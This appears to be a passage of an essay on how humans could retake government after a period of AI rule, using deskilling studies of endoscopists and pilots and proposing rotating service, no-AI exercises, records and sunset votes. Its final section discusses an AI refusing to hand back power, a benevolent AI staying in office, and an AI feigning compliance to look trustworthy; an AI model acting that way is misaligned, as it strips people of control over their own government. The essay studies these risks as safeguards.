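One reply is that keeping the institutions isn't enough, because a ministry could keep its offices and legal powers while its staff gradually lost the ability to use them. Officials who comment on an AI's proposals practise judging its solutions, but not thinking up options, putting the steps in order, deciding under pressure or carrying the decision through.

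On this view, even officials' judgement would eventually suffer. An official who has closed a hospital herself knows that the ambulance contracts have to change first, so she checks for this in the AI's plan. A successor who has only read plans may not know to check. AI would probably also take over the most difficult decisions first, and officials learn the most from making those. Their comments on the AI's plans might sound competent for years after they had lost the ability to do the work. If the AI governed well, nothing would reveal the loss, and training people to replace the AI would look like a waste of money.

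The claim about judgement may be too strong, since many good editors have never written a novel. But an editor usually can't take over and finish the novel, and officials would have to do something similar if AI handed government back to them.

### Endoscopists and pilots

Doctors and pilots have already handed some of their work to machines, so researchers can test how well they still do it without the machines. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three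 months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. This trial counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so only changes within each row of the table are comparable:

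| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group lost a significant amount of skill. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI, but they showed no significant lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients.

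The Polish result has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, which suggests that something besides their skill may have changed.

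The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss either. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that relies on the Polish study for this question, Sánchez (2026) concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting such effects are. The Norwegian results make a large effect look less likely, at least for spotting polyps.

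Pilots have used automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different systems switched off. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, though most rarely practised without any automation. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were, working out what came next and diagnosing faults. Only one completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew so slowly that they set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

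Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flights also made more navigation errors, so people who watch a machine closely may keep more of their skill. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it can't show how much skill these pilots had lost.

Long experience doesn't seem to stop people from losing skills they don't practise. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots landing by hand, recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. People may also not notice that their skills have declined. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) describes a test of 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled but flew all five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline licence.

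The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how badly a sudden return of control to people can go. In 2009, an airspeed sensor gave faulty readings over the Atlantic, and the plane's automatic systems returned control to the crew. The plane stalled and crashed, killing everyone aboard. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes.

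### How much of this applies to governing?

The pilots' results are more worrying than the doctors' because governing is more like navigation and diagnosis than like steering. A finance minister has to notice that something is wrong, work out why, and decide what to do before it gets worse, and the pilots seemed to have trouble keeping these skills.

But pilots have seconds to react, while most ministers have weeks and can ask for help. Ministers also work within organisations that can make up for their inexperience. When Tony Blair became Britain's prime minister in 1997, he had never held a government post, and neither had most of his ministers. They managed partly because experienced civil servants had kept the ministries running.

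After a long period of AI government, there might be no such civil servants. When Congo became independent in 1960, Belgians held nearly all the senior administrative posts because Belgium had kept Congolese people out of them. The army mutinied within days, most of the Belgian officials left, and the new government had hardly anyone with the experience to replace them. Congo also faced a secession that Belgium supported, so inexperience was only one of its problems, but it made the others much harder to solve.

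The studies of doctors and pilots also concern people who once had the skill. Thirty years after a handoff, most officials would never have governed without AI, so they would have to learn it from scratch. The state might also be much more complicated by then. An AI could run a tax system with a separate rate for every household, which even the best tax officials of 2026 could not operate.

### Practice, records and votes

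Readiness costs money every year and may never be needed. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, notes that armies have the same problem, because soldiers must stay prepared for tasks they may never perform for real.

The most thorough way to keep a skill is to keep using it. A country could leave some areas of policy to people, who would set the budget and write the rules without AI advice, and live with the consequences. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar partial deference, in which people rely on AIs in some fields and do the work themselves in others.

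People would make worse decisions in these areas than the AI would. This is a reason to choose areas where mistakes do little harm, but running museums wouldn't teach anyone much about running a currency. Regional transport might be a reasonable compromise, because it involves large budgets, safety, angry residents and an occasional crisis. If an AI would have prevented five more road deaths a year, those deaths would result from the arrangement, and the region's residents could fairly ask why they should be the ones at risk. Regions might have to take turns. The arrangement would have failed if officials secretly asked an AI what to do. One sign of this would be that their decisions became almost identical to those the AI would have made.

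Permanent staff would know these jobs best, but there would be few of them and they would eventually retire. Rotating service would spread the experience more widely. If 5,000 people served at a time, each for two years, 2,500 would finish every year. If their experience stayed useful for another six years, the country would have about 20,000 people who were serving or had recently served. At £50,000 each, the salaries would cost £250 million a year, and the public would also suffer from the mistakes of people who were always fairly new. The state could probably rely on volunteers, since it would need competent people more than a representative sample.

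The six years are a guess, probably an optimistic one if people don't practise after they leave. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had stopped flying lost, within four months, much of their ability to follow procedures and recognise problems. The country could test how long skills last by recalling some former members without warning and asking them to do their old jobs. It should also check how many decisions people make during their service, because attending meetings for two years without deciding much wouldn't prepare anyone to govern.

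Exercises without AI could keep former members in practice and test everyone else. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, which is mainly about chemical plants, asks whether an institution could run under stress for 72 hours without AI if it had to do so this week. It calls a fallback fake if everyone assumes that staff can switch to manual operation but nobody has tried. A real one has set conditions for switching the AI off, a person with the authority to do it, a procedure that staff have rehearsed, and managers who have watched them carry it out. Afterwards, the AI should at first return only as an adviser, while people stay in charge and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

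The right length would vary. A pensions office could get through 72 hours by doing nothing, so it should have to handle a full month of pension payments, whereas air traffic control might struggle within minutes. The organisers should also choose problems that staff haven't rehearsed. In the simulator study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

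An exercise on the real system would make some pensions late or wrong, while one on a copy would be safer but less realistic. Warning signs would include the office taking longer each year to get running properly, more errors, a falling share of staff who had ever taken part, and ministers repeatedly postponing the exercise. Staff might also avoid practice for fear of having their mistakes recorded. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because the airline's monitoring system might flag their mistakes, and that many airlines discourage or forbid it on ordinary flights. Officials should therefore be able to do badly in an exercise without damaging their careers.

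People taking over would also need records they could read and trust: the laws in force, the accounts, who owns which land, what the state owes to whom, and why the AI made its main decisions. Copies should be kept somewhere the AI can't alter them. Keeping government simple enough for people to use the records would be harder than storing them. The AI might have to give up its separate tax rate for every household, or maintain a cruder set of rules for people to use in an emergency. To test the records, a team could pick 50 pensioners at random and try to work out their pensions from the records alone. If the team couldn't do it, or its answers differed from the AI's, the records wouldn't be good enough.

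A sunset clause would end the AI's authority on a fixed date unless voters renewed it. Britain does something similar with its armed forces. Since 1689 a peacetime army has needed Parliament's consent, and Parliament still has to renew the law governing the forces at least every five years. The renewal is now routine, and a vote on an AI government could easily become routine too.

A fixed renewal date would make it harder for the AI to make commitments beyond it, such as a 20-year climate plan. Voters might also dismiss a good government after one bad week, so it would be sensible to end the AI's authority gradually, over a year or two after a "no" vote. The vote would be nearly worthless if people supported renewal only because nobody could tell them what would happen otherwise. It would help to publish the results of the latest exercises before the vote, with a plan for who would take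 over each ministry.

### What if the AI won't leave?

All of this assumes that the AI would agree to give up power. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares an untrustworthy AI to a chief executive whose board tries to fire him and finds that it can't. An AI that controlled the army, the power stations and the payment system could refuse to hand back government even if people had 20,000 trained officials, a perfect archive and a 90% vote for handback.

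This is the most serious objection to preparing for handback, and no amount of preparation can resolve it. Being prepared could even do harm if it made people less worried about giving an AI decisive power.

People's readiness to govern would matter even if the AI was willing to leave. An AI that cared about pensioners would hesitate to hand their pensions to a ministry that couldn't pay them, so a benevolent AI might stay in office indefinitely if the public was unprepared. Someone other than the AI should decide in advance what counts as ready, and being able to govern tolerably should be enough.

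Readiness would also make a threat to remove the AI more credible if it was unwilling to leave but had limited power, for example because human soldiers could still refuse its orders.

People might not know whether their AI would give up power if asked. They could test it by taking back one ministry for a month, on a date the AI hadn't chosen. Compliance would be much weaker evidence than refusal, because an AI that meant to keep power permanently might give up the transport ministry for a month to look trustworthy.

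Engineers could also train the AI specifically to give up power when asked. Kokotajlo thinks suitably trained AIs could be more reliable than people at keeping agreements, and an AI with otherwise bad aims might still keep this promise. But if its aims were bad because its training had failed, the training for this promise might have failed too.

Even if an AI were willing to hand back government, a country might be in a difficult position if its rivals were still governed by AI. Competition would still push companies to hand decisions to AI, and *Keeping Humans in the Loop* suggests that it might push armies and governments to do so too. The country might therefore have to take back its schools and hospitals first and leave its air defences to AI until its rivals agreed to take back theirs, but the AI would then keep the power that made it hardest to remove.
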